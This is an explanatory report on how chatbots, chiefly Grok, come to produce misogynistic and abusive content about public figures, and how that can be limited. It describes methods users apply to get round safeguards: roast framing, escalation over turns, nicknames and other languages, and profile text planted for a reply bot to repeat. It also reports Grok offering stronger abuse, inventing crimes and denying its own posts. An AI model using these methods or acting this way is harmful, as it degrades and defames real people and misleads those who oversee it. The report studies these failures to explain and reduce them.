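# Misogynistic and abusive AI output about public figures: how users prompt it, whom it harms and how it can be limited

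## What prompted abuse is and how a chatbot comes to answer or refuse

In March 2026 a user of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, for a vulgar "roast" of the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, and an obscene post about her appeared on X, as Hirt and Luthi reported for Reuters in *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026). This is an example of prompted abuse, which is degrading, threatening or sexualised content about a real person that an AI system produces because a user asked for it. It may be text or an image. A non-consensual sexualised image shows an identifiable person undressed or in a sexual way without that person's consent, whether the image is a photograph or computer-generated. Many of the targets are public figures, meaning people who are widely known, such as politicians, journalists, campaigners and performers.

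A roast was originally a comic insult of a named person, often a willing guest of honour. On X, the word now commonly refers to requests that Grok attack someone in crude language. The Swiss news site Watson, in a report collected under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1437*, described such requests as the latest gimmick among the network's users. People insulted ministers long before chatbots existed, but degrading text that once took time and effort now takes seconds, as Simone Eymann pointed out in Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok*. Eymann works for the Public Discourse Foundation, which has studied online hate speech with the university ETH Zurich.

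### Five things that one request can mix

People use "abuse" for comments that deserve very different treatment. The table separates five kinds of remark, with examples about a fictional finance minister, Marta Quill.

| Kind of remark | What marks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh criticism of conduct | It attacks something the minister did or said | "Quill's budget robs pensioners to pay for a tax cut. She should resign." |
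| Satire | It exaggerates or invents, to make a point, in a way that no sensible reader takes literally | "Quill has found the missing two billion behind the Treasury sofa, next to the last three finance ministers." |
| Vulgar insult | It expresses crude contempt for the person and contains little or no argument | "Quill is a useless turnip", with an obscenity in place of the turnip |
| Misogynistic abuse | It attacks the minister as a woman, for example through sexual degradation or sexist slurs | "What did you expect? Women can't count." |
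| False statement of fact | It makes an untrue claim that readers may believe | "Quill took a bank's money to bury the audit", when she took none |

A user who wants a crude roast of Quill over her budget is asking for criticism, comedy and vulgarity at once, without saying what the jokes should draw on. If the reply dwells on her body, it contains misogynistic abuse, and if it mentions a bribe that nobody paid, it contains a false statement of fact, though the user asked for neither. This mixture also explains some of the disagreement over particular posts. In the Keller-Sutter case, a ministry spokesperson said that vulgar insults fall outside freedom of expression and that hatred of women must be fought. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, told Swissinfo that free speech also protects "offensive, shocking or disturbing" statements,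 especially political ones, though the answer under Swiss law would depend on the particular message. They disagree about vulgar insults, but someone could agree with either of them and still think that a sexist slur or an invented bribe should be treated differently.

### From request to reply

The model receives more than the user's message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its source: OpenAI, the developer who built the application, the user, the model itself, or a tool such as a web browser. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, come before the user's message, and users normally do not see them. They may set a tone or name subjects to avoid. On a social network, the model may also receive the surrounding thread, including the post under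 discussion and other people's replies, so even a very short request may come with a lot of hostile material.

The labels determine which instructions take priority. OpenAI ranks its own fixed ("root") rules first, then system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and, last, guidelines that context alone can override. Quoted text and tool results have no authority by default, so the model should not obey an order to insult someone that appears inside a quoted post. But the model learns to follow this ranking through training, which can fail. It receives the labels and messages together as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words).

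From that sequence the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the reply is complete. If *c* stands for everything that entered the model, and the reply consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, then

P(reply | *c*) = P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *c*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

The software uses the same formula to generate a refusal, a reply that declines all or part of a request, as it does for any other string of tokens, and some inputs make a refusal more likely than others. Since the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, the same request can bring a refusal on one attempt and an insult on the next. Each token also affects the ones after it, so a reply that starts by complying will probably continue to comply.

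Training sets these probabilities. The model first learns to predict text from enormous collections, much of it from the web, where insults are common. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), a review of 200 studies, cites research that found that hate speech and slurs entrenched in such collections reappear in models' output. The developer then trains the model on conversations and on judgements of its replies, which makes the preferred kind of reply more likely.

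Developers choose which responses count as preferred, and OpenAI has published its own choices. It bans demeaning people for a protected trait, including gender, and users cannot lift that ban. Its rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is a default that users can override with an explicit request, as long as the result breaks no other rule. A vulgar insult may therefore be acceptable where misogynistic abuse is not. OpenAI illustrates the default with a short, balding professor who asks for a roast of himself, and it treats a flat refusal as a mistake. Refusing a legitimate request like this is called over-refusal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also uses the example of a user who asks to be roasted. Both cases are easy because the target volunteered, but the rule's wording covers individuals in general, including those who did not volunteer, such as a finance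 minister. These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to either rule.

OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully follow the document, partly because training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite. OpenAI also says that training cannot cover every situation that arises with real users, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new circumstances. For example, a model might refuse a plain request for a sexual insult but write much the same thing when asked for a poem.

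Developers can add classifiers, which are separate models that label a request or an output, for example as harassment. Based on the label, the product can block a request before the main model writes anything, discard a finished reply, or pass either to a reviewer. The user may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the main model or a classifier.

### Private chatbots and reply bots

The last step is delivery, which varies widely between products. A private chatbot shows its reply to the person who asked, who must copy the text and post it elsewhere to make it public, usually from their own account. A reply bot is a chatbot with its own social media account that answers in public when users tag it. Its reply is published as soon as the system releases it, without anyone having to read it first, in a thread where the target and the target's followers may see it.

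Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), runs both the Grok chat assistant and the @grok account on X, and publishes prompts for each. A test of the assistant alone would be weak evidence of how the account behaves, since the instructions, the surrounding text and the audience can all differ.

In *KI ohne Verantwortung?*, a German essay on the sexualised images that Grok made of real women and minors, the legal scholars Beck and Nussbaum (2026) stress how much power X holds by generating the content, distributing it and designing the system that does both. They see this as a structural question of responsibility that goes beyond the misconduct of individual users. When a user carries text from one company's chatbot to another company's network, neither company controls the whole process. Even on X, however, it can be unclear who published what. The AI Incident Database describes the Keller-Sutter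 output as publicly visible and shareable, while Swissinfo reports that the user shared the generated text on X afterwards.

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a notorious forerunner of today's reply bots, on Twitter (now X). Tay imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American woman and was supposed to learn from the people it talked to. Users fed it racist and sexist material. Many of the worst posts came from users telling it to repeat their words, but others did not; one mocked the choice of Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic champion and a trans woman, as a woman of the year. Microsoft shut the bot down within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 posts. Its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Public bots still attract people who want to see them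 misbehave, but present-day chatbots generally do not retrain themselves in the middle of a conversation, so a hostile user mainly affects the replies in that conversation or thread.

### Why the model has no settled view of its target

The chatbot probably has nothing against the minister in the ordinary sense, although its insulting reply reads like an opinion. The model learned from the writing of both admirers and hecklers and can continue in the manner of either, so in a fresh chat it can write Quill a warm tribute. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what should count as an individual in a language model, sets out the theory that the model is a simulator of characters. Imitating a person-like agent is an effective way to predict what comes next in a text, so in training the model learns to infer which character fits the context and to write accordingly. Later training favors one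 character, the helpful assistant, but a request for a roast calls for a different one, something like an insult comic.

Even a model's description of itself can change with the character it is playing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to act as a judge and then asked it what it was. Without any intervention, it said it was a large language model with no personal opinions. When the researchers adjusted its internal activity to steer it away from its assistant character, it answered in a theatrical, mystical voice and dodged the question of whether it was a language model. These are selected answers from a single model, but they make it hard to treat one crude reply as the sincere view of a speaker with a fixed character.

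The programmer Simon Willison quotes xAI's explanation of a fault in Grok 4. When a user asked the model what it thought, xAI said, it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or its founder, Elon Musk, might have said on the topic. In a roast, a model can similarly take its opinion from the user's request and the thread.

A chatbot's behaviour in character also depends on the underlying model. *ANIMASK* (2026) turned 40 books and scripts into simulated story worlds, had six models play the characters, and compared each action with what the same model did without the character. In about three quarters of the 3,846 decisions examined, the model's default was already within what the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious. The paper concludes that the persona determines who the character is, while the model determines how far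 the character will go. Applying this to roasts is a guess, because the study covered choices in stories, not insults to ministers. Plausibly, though, two models that both agree to play an insult comic could stop at very different points.

A model's output about a public figure can be biased even if the model has no settled view of that person. A model trained on many sexual insults about women in politics may produce similar ones when a user asks only for something nasty about a female politician.

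### Abuse on request and errors nobody asked for

Chatbots also harm people's reputations when no one intends it. A user might ask an innocent question about Quill's career and get an answer that includes a fraud conviction she never had. OpenAI classes this as an execution error, and its examples include inaccurate, damaging information about a person that social media may amplify. It has a separate category for harmful instructions, where the model causes harm by doing what the user or developer asked. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish between harms that arise directly from a model's output and deliberate misuse. Prompted abuse belongs with harmful instructions and misuse. The distinction matters because better fact-checking would help prevent the invented conviction but not an insult that the user requested.

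Sometimes a chatbot's output comes from an instruction the user cannot see, rather than from the user's request or a simple mistake. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The technology site Neowin reported xAI's explanation that someone had changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

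Real cases can combine these causes, which makes them hard to classify. The AI Incident Database describes the output in the Keller-Sutter case as prompted by a user, but its automatic labels list the AI as the main cause and the harm as intentional. When a roast contains an invented crime, the user may have asked for the contempt and the model may have added the crime unasked. Separating the user's contribution from the model's requires the whole exchange, including the system prompt and any thread. Hirt and Luthi report that the user in the Keller-Sutter case had deleted both the chat and the post within two days.

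## How users get a chatbot to insult a named person

Many users have got a chatbot to produce abuse without any technical skill, including the Swiss user who asked Grok for a roast of Karin Keller-Sutter. Many of the users whose requests caused scandals on X in 2025 and 2026 wrote an ordinary sentence that named a target and asked for abuse, rather than a jailbreak, which is what engineers call a request designed to get round a model's safeguards.

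A user in a chat window can change the model's input but cannot retrain the model. A method works if its input makes an abusive reply fairly likely and no classifier blocks that reply. The user can change the request, the reason given for it, the style, the character the model plays, the earlier turns of the conversation, the words that identify the target, or the other text the bot reads. Real requests often combine several of these changes.

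### Asking outright

A plain request for abuse is undisguised, which makes it the easiest kind to detect, both for a model trained against abuse and for any classifier that screens requests. If it works anyway, either the developer allows that kind of content or the safeguards are weak.

In July 2025 a user of X asked Grok for a plan to break into the home of Will Stancil, an American political commentator. Grok replied with a plan for a break-in and a sexual assault, according to TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk*. Users often present harmful requests as fiction or hypotheticals, but in the exchange TheWrap quotes, the word "hypothetically" comes from Grok's reply, not the user's request.

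A refusal costs the user very little, because the same request may succeed on another attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing an abusive reply, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that has learned to refuse a particular request firmly may refuse it all 20 times. Similarly, if 1,000 people each try once and the request succeeds 1% of the time, about ten of them will receive an abusive reply, and if the chatbot is a reply bot, all ten replies will be public.

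### Jokes, crude language and rude characters

Calling the abuse a roast makes its purpose seem harmless. This affects the model's estimate of what kind of text the user wants and how it applies any rule that depends on context. A model that follows OpenAI's rules will roast a user who volunteers, but it must determine whether any other target is willing, and a short request may not indicate this. A classifier that reads only requests has a similar difficulty, because the word "roast" and a politician's name are both innocuous and the hostile words first appear in the reply.

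A game works in much the same way but adds rules. If the rules forbid skipping a turn, the model must keep answering, whether or not the user also tells it to insult someone. Refusing then breaks the rules, and a model trained to be helpful may be less likely to refuse.

Users also ask for crude language and for no restraint, often in the same sentence, but the two requests have different effects. Swearing is not abuse in itself, and a developer may reasonably allow it. But a crude style can affect the content. If a user requests a vulgar paragraph about Marta Quill, the fictional finance minister, the model may produce sexual insults learned from its training data even if the user did not ask for them. A user who demands no restraint works against refusal more directly, by asking the model to ignore its usual caution without specifying what to write.

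A user can have the chatbot speak as a rude character, either by describing one in a message or by picking one from a menu if the product has one. A menu option usually works through the developer's instructions, which rank above the user's, so a company that offers an insulting mode has already written part of the request for insults. In either case, a polite refusal would be out of character. The ANIMASK study of characters in stories suggested that a cautious model may still hold back.

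### Escalation, nicknames and other languages

Some users begin with a mild request and raise the severity over several turns. Suppose a user asks for a comic verse about Quill's budget, then for a ruder one, then for one about her looks. By the third request, the model's input includes two of its own jokes mocking her, so another joke is a natural continuation. Each request also asks for only a little more than the last. A classifier that checks each message separately may miss the escalation, because a message such as "make it harsher" contains no target and no insult.

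Slang, nicknames and languages other than English can make it harder for a chatbot's safeguards to recognise what the user is asking. A filter that looks for politicians' full names may miss a nickname that the main model understands. A classifier can also miss regional slang if its training data contained little of it. Developers have generally put more safety work into English than into smaller languages, so safeguards may be weaker in those languages. But people also use slang and their own language because that is how they normally write, so unusual wording does not prove that a user meant to evade the safeguards.

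### The Keller-Sutter exchange

On 10 March 2026 the Swiss user asked Grok in German to roast the finance minister. The user identified her by her office and initials, added a patronising nickname and asked for crude street language, according to The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026). Swissinfo describes the request's wording as both sexualised and vulgar. The Swiss newspaper Aargauer Zeitung, in a report collected by the AI Incident Database, wrote that the user specifically told the bot to be vulgar and sexist.

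The user therefore combined several methods by asking outright, calling the abuse a roast, demanding crude language and using a nickname. None of these hid much, because anyone who follows Swiss politics could identify the minister from her office and initials, and the user said openly what kind of text they wanted. The use of German probably didn't matter either, since English-speaking users got comparable abuse from Grok that same week.

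Grok complied with a reply that used expletives about the minister and her work, according to Hirt and Luthi. Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok's Sexist Outburst* (2026) calls the language vulgar and sexist, and quotes the ministry calling it a "blatant denigration of a woman". The case suggests that Grok's safeguards did not stop an openly sexist request. Because the request was already sexist, the case is weak evidence that a model will add misogyny unasked when a user wants something rude about a woman.

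Grok followed the insults with an offer to write something more extreme or to target someone else. Chatbots commonly end a reply by offering further help, and here the help offered was more abuse. The offer made escalation easier because the user only had to say yes. It also suggests that the model had not been close to refusing, since a model that was would be unlikely to propose a stronger version. Hirt and Luthi do not mention any answer to the offer.

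By 12 March the user had deleted the chat and the post. The user later told the Swiss newspaper Tages-Anzeiger, which first reported the minister's criminal complaint, that it had been a "harmless technical exercise" to see what Grok could do. This is the only account of the user's motive, and the user had an obvious reason to play the matter down. It may still be partly true, because roasts were popular on X. Bloomberg notes that Grok's insults of celebrities and others had already caused several public rows, and Ars Technica (2026) reported that Musk had encouraged Grok's roasts. But the user could have seen what Grok would write without posting it publicly, so curiosity explains the request better than the post.

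### Who published the post

The sources disagree about whether Grok or the user posted the insults on X. Hirt and Luthi, citing a ministry spokesperson, say that the user published a post Grok had created. Swissinfo also says that the user shared the text after Grok generated it. *Swiss Finance Minister Files Criminal Complaint Over Grok AI-Generated Abuse* (2026), a summary from the OECD's incident monitor, says instead that Grok "generated and published" the remarks. That summary is labelled as AI-generated, so it is a poor source for this detail. The Next Web says that the post appeared on Keller-Sutter's feed.

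A user who deleted both a chat and a post had more likely talked to the Grok assistant and then posted its output than tagged the reply bot in public. People on X can ordinarily delete posts from their own accounts but not posts by @grok, so a user who had tagged the bot could have removed the request, but Grok's answer would normally have stayed up until the company removed it. The Next Web's version is harder to reconcile with this, because nobody can post from the minister's account without access to it. The article may mean that the insults appeared as a reply under one of her posts.

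Some doubt remains because the spokesperson represents the person who complained and the originals are gone. The best-supported account is that Grok wrote the text and the user then published it. If so, the user could have read the insults and kept them private, unlike people who tag a reply bot.

### The "vulgar" requests of March 2026

Around the time of the Keller-Sutter exchange, Grok was posting abuse in reply to users who tagged it. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026), published on 8 March, two days before the exchange, described a trend that had grown over the preceding days, in which X users asked the bot for "vulgar" comments with nothing held back. Sky News, for which Harris reports, had analysed Grok's public replies and found obscene, racist ones about Islam and Hinduism, as well as others about disasters in which football supporters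 had died.

Most of these replies attacked groups, but they show what a request for vulgarity can produce. Grok falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 of them. The police had made the same accusation at first, and the victims' families campaigned against it for decades. In 2016, new inquests found that the victims had been unlawfully killed. Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reported that Grok also produced derogatory replies about the deaths at the Heysel stadium, the late Liverpool forward Diogo Jota and the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed eight Manchester United players.

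The requests seem to have been plain and deliberate. GB News' *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'* reports that one user asked Grok for a post attacking Liverpool supporters and told it to mention both Hillsborough and Heysel. An account branded with the name of Celtic, the Glasgow football club, asked Grok to be vulgar about the club's rivals, Rangers, and not to hold back. Grok's reply blamed Rangers for the 1971 disaster at their own stadium, Ibrox. In Harris's account, the user specified the target and the tone, and the accusation came from the model. Similarly, a user who asks only for a crude paragraph about a minister could get one that accuses the minister of an invented crime.

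Harris gives examples but does not say how many "vulgar" requests users made or what share of them Grok answered, so the article cannot show how reliable the method was. Users are also more likely to share a shocking reply than a refusal, and reporters are more likely to find it.

Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X, and the British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". X deleted the posts that Sky News had flagged and some of those the clubs had complained about, but Inside World Football reported on 9 March that others were still visible. On the same day, members of the British parliament's foreign affairs committee questioned Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*). Fernández told them that the company had acted on posts and that its engineers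 were investigating how to prevent more, according to *X Investigates Grok After Offensive Posts on Hillsborough and Munich*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news. GB News noted that xAI had made no public statement. LBC, a British radio station, reported that many of the posts had gone but that the company had announced no change to how Grok handles requests to be "vulgar".

The company may have changed Grok without announcing it. Harris found that some requests for "vulgar" comments received no reply, and suggested that the company had programmed Grok not to respond to certain terms. That is possible, but reply bots can also miss requests for reasons such as heavy traffic, and a few unanswered posts are not enough to show the cause. Users could also easily avoid a block on one English word, even by accident, by using a synonym or a translation.

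The Keller-Sutter exchange took place the day after Fernández spoke to the committee. Whatever the engineers had changed by then did not block a request in German for crude abuse of a named minister. The reply bot may still have become less compliant. The deletions suggest that the user was talking to the separate Grok assistant, and a new filter on the @grok account might not have applied there.

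Meanwhile, Grok was answering people who objected to the football posts. In one reply, it wrote that the post about Liverpool supporters was not hate speech under British law because football supporters are not a protected group. It also noted that supporters had been prosecuted for chants mocking Hillsborough, but said its own post was different, a "prompted, exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter".

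Users had asked for the posts, and Grok would presumably not have written them otherwise. But a request for vulgarity does not explain why Grok falsely accused a club's supporters. Grok also wrote the defence of the insult, in reply to a new message, so it was not a considered statement by X or xAI. A different objection might have produced an apology.

### Planting text for the bot to repeat

A reply bot may read the thread around a request, and sometimes the profiles of the people in it. Users can put abusive words there and then send a harmless-looking request to repeat or describe them. A classifier that checks only the user's message will miss the abuse, and the main model may treat the task as simple copying. In 2016, users of Microsoft's Tay also told the bot to repeat their words, but they had to include those words in the message.

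Hostile text in a thread can also influence a reply even when nobody planted it for that purpose. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an outdated instruction that made the bot mirror the tone of posts on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the @grok account said the instruction had led the bot to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. With an instruction like that, if a user tags the bot under many insults about Quill, those insults already set much of the tone for its reply, even if the request is mild.

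The clearest case of planted text targeted Musk. On 11 August 2026 Grok falsely stated on X that Musk viewed child sexual abuse material, and posted a call for his assassination. Users had found that they could write such things in their own profiles and ask Grok to repeat them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). The story appears to have started with Futurism, an American technology site, which InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) credits with the report. InternetUA took its 14 August article from another Ukrainian outlet, TSN, and IBTimes UK covered the incident the next day. None of these articles documents why the users did it.

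When users asked Grok to explain the posts, it replied that the accusation had no evidence and resulted from prompt injection. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) repeats that label. Prompt injection normally means placing an instruction in material that a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows that instruction instead of the user's. The label fits this case only loosely because, according to the published descriptions, the accusations were in the profiles and users openly told Grok to repeat them.

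The difference affects which safeguard could have worked. Training a model to ignore commands inside quoted text, as OpenAI's rules require its own models to do, would help against a profile that contains a hidden command. It would do much less when the user asks for a quotation, because the user is entitled to give instructions. To catch an abusive quotation, a system has to check either the profile text or its own reply before publishing it.

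Unlike the roasts, these posts were probably more than the company would tolerate, since they accused its own founder of a serious crime. But users could plant a false claim about anyone, such as a minister, in the same way. The method also makes the claim appear to come from Grok. Few people would take an anonymous profile as evidence against a public figure, but Musk has promoted Grok as a "maximum truth-seeking" system, and someone who sees only the bot's post may not know that it is copying a stranger's words. Grok's post remains even if the user then edits the profile.

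## Why some systems comply and others refuse

One chatbot may refuse a request that another answers with a string of insults, and the same chatbot may refuse a request one day and comply two days later. Grok's behaviour changed about that quickly in July 2025, and the developer's changes are unusually well documented. Some causes of compliance arise during training, months before anyone uses the product, while others are in a few lines of text that the developer can rewrite within hours.

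### Abusive text in the training data

Models pick up sexual insults about politicians from web text, and a change of instructions can bring that material out. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that the changes to Grok in July 2025 appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. xAI also trained Grok partly on posts from X, where false claims are common, according to an expert at the Poynter Institute interviewed by Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

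In June 2025 Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. The replies included the old smear that Michelle Obama is a man. It is unclear whether xAI used the replies, but a model trained on such material could learn false, gendered attacks on real women.

Safety training usually seems to teach a chatbot to withhold abuse that it could still write. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (ICML 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed selected weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and checked what the model could no longer do. Many kinds of harmful output depended on the same small set of weights, which was distinct from the weights behind the model's benign abilities. The paper also calls the safeguards of trained models brittle because jailbreaks routinely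 bypass them.

Training data explains why chatbots can produce abuse, but it explains much less about why they differ, because the big developers all train on enormous amounts of web text. It also cannot explain a change in a chatbot's behaviour within two days.

### Training that rewards compliance

After the first stage of training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and also to refuse some of them. When a user asks for a cruel roast, these two aims conflict. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful output from 23 models, lists "competing objectives" among the known ways safeguards fail. The term comes from earlier work by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt.

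A simplified formula shows how the competition can play out. Suppose that the only possible replies are to comply or to refuse, that *h* measures everything pushing the model to comply, and that *r* measures everything pushing it to refuse. A standard way to turn two such scores into a probability is

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r* − *h*))

where exp is the exponential function. If *r* is 3 points above *h*, the model complies about 5% of the time. Now add 3 points to *h*, perhaps through a joking tone or a system prompt that asks for entertaining replies, and the model complies half the time. If *r* had started 8 points above *h*, the same addition would have raised compliance only from 0.03% to 0.7%. The numbers are invented, but they show why one change in wording could transform one chatbot and barely affect another.

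Developers have reasons to keep *r* from growing too large. A company may count a flat refusal of a harmless joke as an error and train against it, as OpenAI's rules on roasts show. Models can also comply when they should refuse. After Grok's posts of July 2025, Musk wrote that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", as Czopek reported.

### Refusals that do not carry over

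The second failure that Ma and colleagues take from the earlier work is "mismatched generalization". The first stage of training covers far more languages, dialects and styles than the examples of proper refusals do. A model may therefore correctly interpret a request in a language or style in which it never learned to refuse.

Refusals can depend more on particular words than on the seriousness of the act. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) asked ten models for moral judgements about violence against men and women. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 16 times when the question concerned abusing a woman and never when it concerned torturing one, although torture is at least as serious. A plausible reason is that "abuse" appears more often than "torture" in examples of requests to refuse, but the refusal counts alone cannot establish that.

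Repeated prompting can also make refusals less frequent. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect in every model and template tested. If this holds for requests about public figures, a user who keeps asking is more likely to succeed than if each attempt were independent.

Refusal can also depend on the target. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal rates for toxic requests vary with the demographic group under attack. It also examined whether users could exploit this by having a model adapt text about an unprotected group to fit a protected one. A safeguard that covers only some targets may therefore protect even those targets less than it appears to.

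### How Grok's instructions changed in July 2025

Retraining a model takes time, but a new system prompt takes effect as soon as the developer installs it. System prompts can shield particular people as well as expose them. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Czopek, an xAI engineer blamed the change on an employee who did not understand the company's culture, and said xAI had reversed it.

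In July the changes had the opposite effect. On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, on Sunday 6 July according to NPR, the company added lines to Grok's published prompt. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that by Tuesday morning users were already complaining about the bot's politics.

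A second change was not visible to the public. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, an update to the code behind @grok restored a set of old instructions, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed three lines in particular: a description of Grok as blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to mirror the tone of posts on X, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

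A bot that is allowed to offend has one less reason to refuse an abusive request, and a refusal is rarely the most engaging reply. xAI said that Grok's instructions had led it to put engagement ahead of its core values in some cases.

On Tuesday 8 July Grok praised Hitler, repeated offensive stereotypes about Jews and wrote violent rape narratives for users who asked. The faulty update ran for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. Grok stopped posting text that afternoon. The same day xAI removed the published line about politically incorrect claims, began deleting posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts. It later removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new prompt.

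Only part of this reversal lasted. On 15 July xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also found that instruction in the published prompt for Grok 4, launched on 9 July. xAI had disowned the three old lines, but it evidently still wanted Grok to give politically incorrect answers.

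Outsiders cannot fully check this account. Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Anyone reading the public file that Monday night would have seen the weekend's changes but not the ones xAI later blamed.

xAI said that it had identified the three lines through ablations, tests in which engineers remove one component at a time and see whether the fault disappears. That is a good method, but the statement gave no results. The conclusion also suited the company because, as The Decoder noted, it put the blame on faulty instructions and spared the underlying model. The timing does favour xAI's explanation over the weekend's published changes, because the worst posts came on Tuesday, after the hidden update. The return of the published line on 15 July points the same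 way, since The Decoder's history of the prompts records no second outburst after it. By then, though, xAI had also changed the model and the code around it.

According to the summary of the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), Nate Persily of Stanford Law School asked whether Grok's posts came from many users prodding it or from instructions that were flawed all along. He was less interested in people tricking a bot into saying terrible things, unless this reflected how it normally performs. Both explanations were partly true in July, because users asked for much of the worst material and the instructions made Grok more likely to supply it.

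### The requests about Will Stancil

Will Stancil, the commentator whose home was the target of Grok's break-in plan, is a Minnesota lawyer who ran for the state's House of Representatives in 2024. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) reported that he counted hundreds of requests for violent material in a single day, many for graphic descriptions of rape. Less than a month earlier, a gunman had killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota lawmaker, at her home. Stancil said the people making the requests were more unnerving than Grok's answers.

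That Tuesday Stancil publicly asked Grok why it would now write rape fantasies for racist accounts when it would not have done so two days earlier. His question allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The target, the network and the kind of request were the same, and presumably so were many of the hostile accounts. The underlying model was probably the same too, because Musk had announced the improved Grok on the Friday, before either date. Users also do not seem to have needed a clever new technique. This suggests that something had changed on xAI's side, as the company said in its statement.

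More requests would have produced more abuse even if Grok had not changed, but they do not explain the abuse by themselves, because Grok's rate of compliance must have been far higher than one request in 200. At that rate, it would have taken about 40,000 requests to get 200 abusive replies. Stancil described hundreds of users and said that Grok "just started spitting them out".

The comparison is much weaker evidence of which change was responsible. xAI updated the published prompt on Sunday, two days before Tuesday's posts, and the hidden update followed on Monday night, so both may fall between the two observations. Stancil also relied on memory for the earlier behaviour, and some of the earlier requests may have been milder or differently worded. Nobody has published a matched set of requests, a count of the earlier refusals or the full instructions in force at each point.

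Abusive replies may also have led to more abuse. Stancil described a "feeding frenzy" in which people wanted to take Grok to new extremes. Each successful request showed others that the bot would comply, and an instruction to match the tone of a thread could lead Grok to imitate earlier violent replies. With hundreds of people involved, a small change in the instructions could therefore have had a large effect.

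Grok's answer to Stancil was that Musk's recent changes had relaxed its "woke filters". This is poor evidence of the cause, although it fits the rest of the story. A model cannot reliably inspect how its developer changed it, and Musk had publicly advertised an update, so Grok could have produced a plausible explanation from that publicity alone. Stancil said that on the same day Grok also denied writing things it had just written.

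The end of the episode does not show what caused it either, because xAI removed a published line, took out old code, added a block on hate speech and paused the bot within a short time. To separate these effects, researchers would need to send the same requests to the same model many times, changing one instruction at a time.

The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, The Decoder reported. By 11 July, changes to the prompts had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, although Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A business version without these editorial instructions gave more neutral answers. The test shows that system prompts can change a model's answers substantially, but that their influence has limits. It did not cover abuse, and repeating it for abuse with only the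 published prompts would leave out a line that xAI itself blamed.

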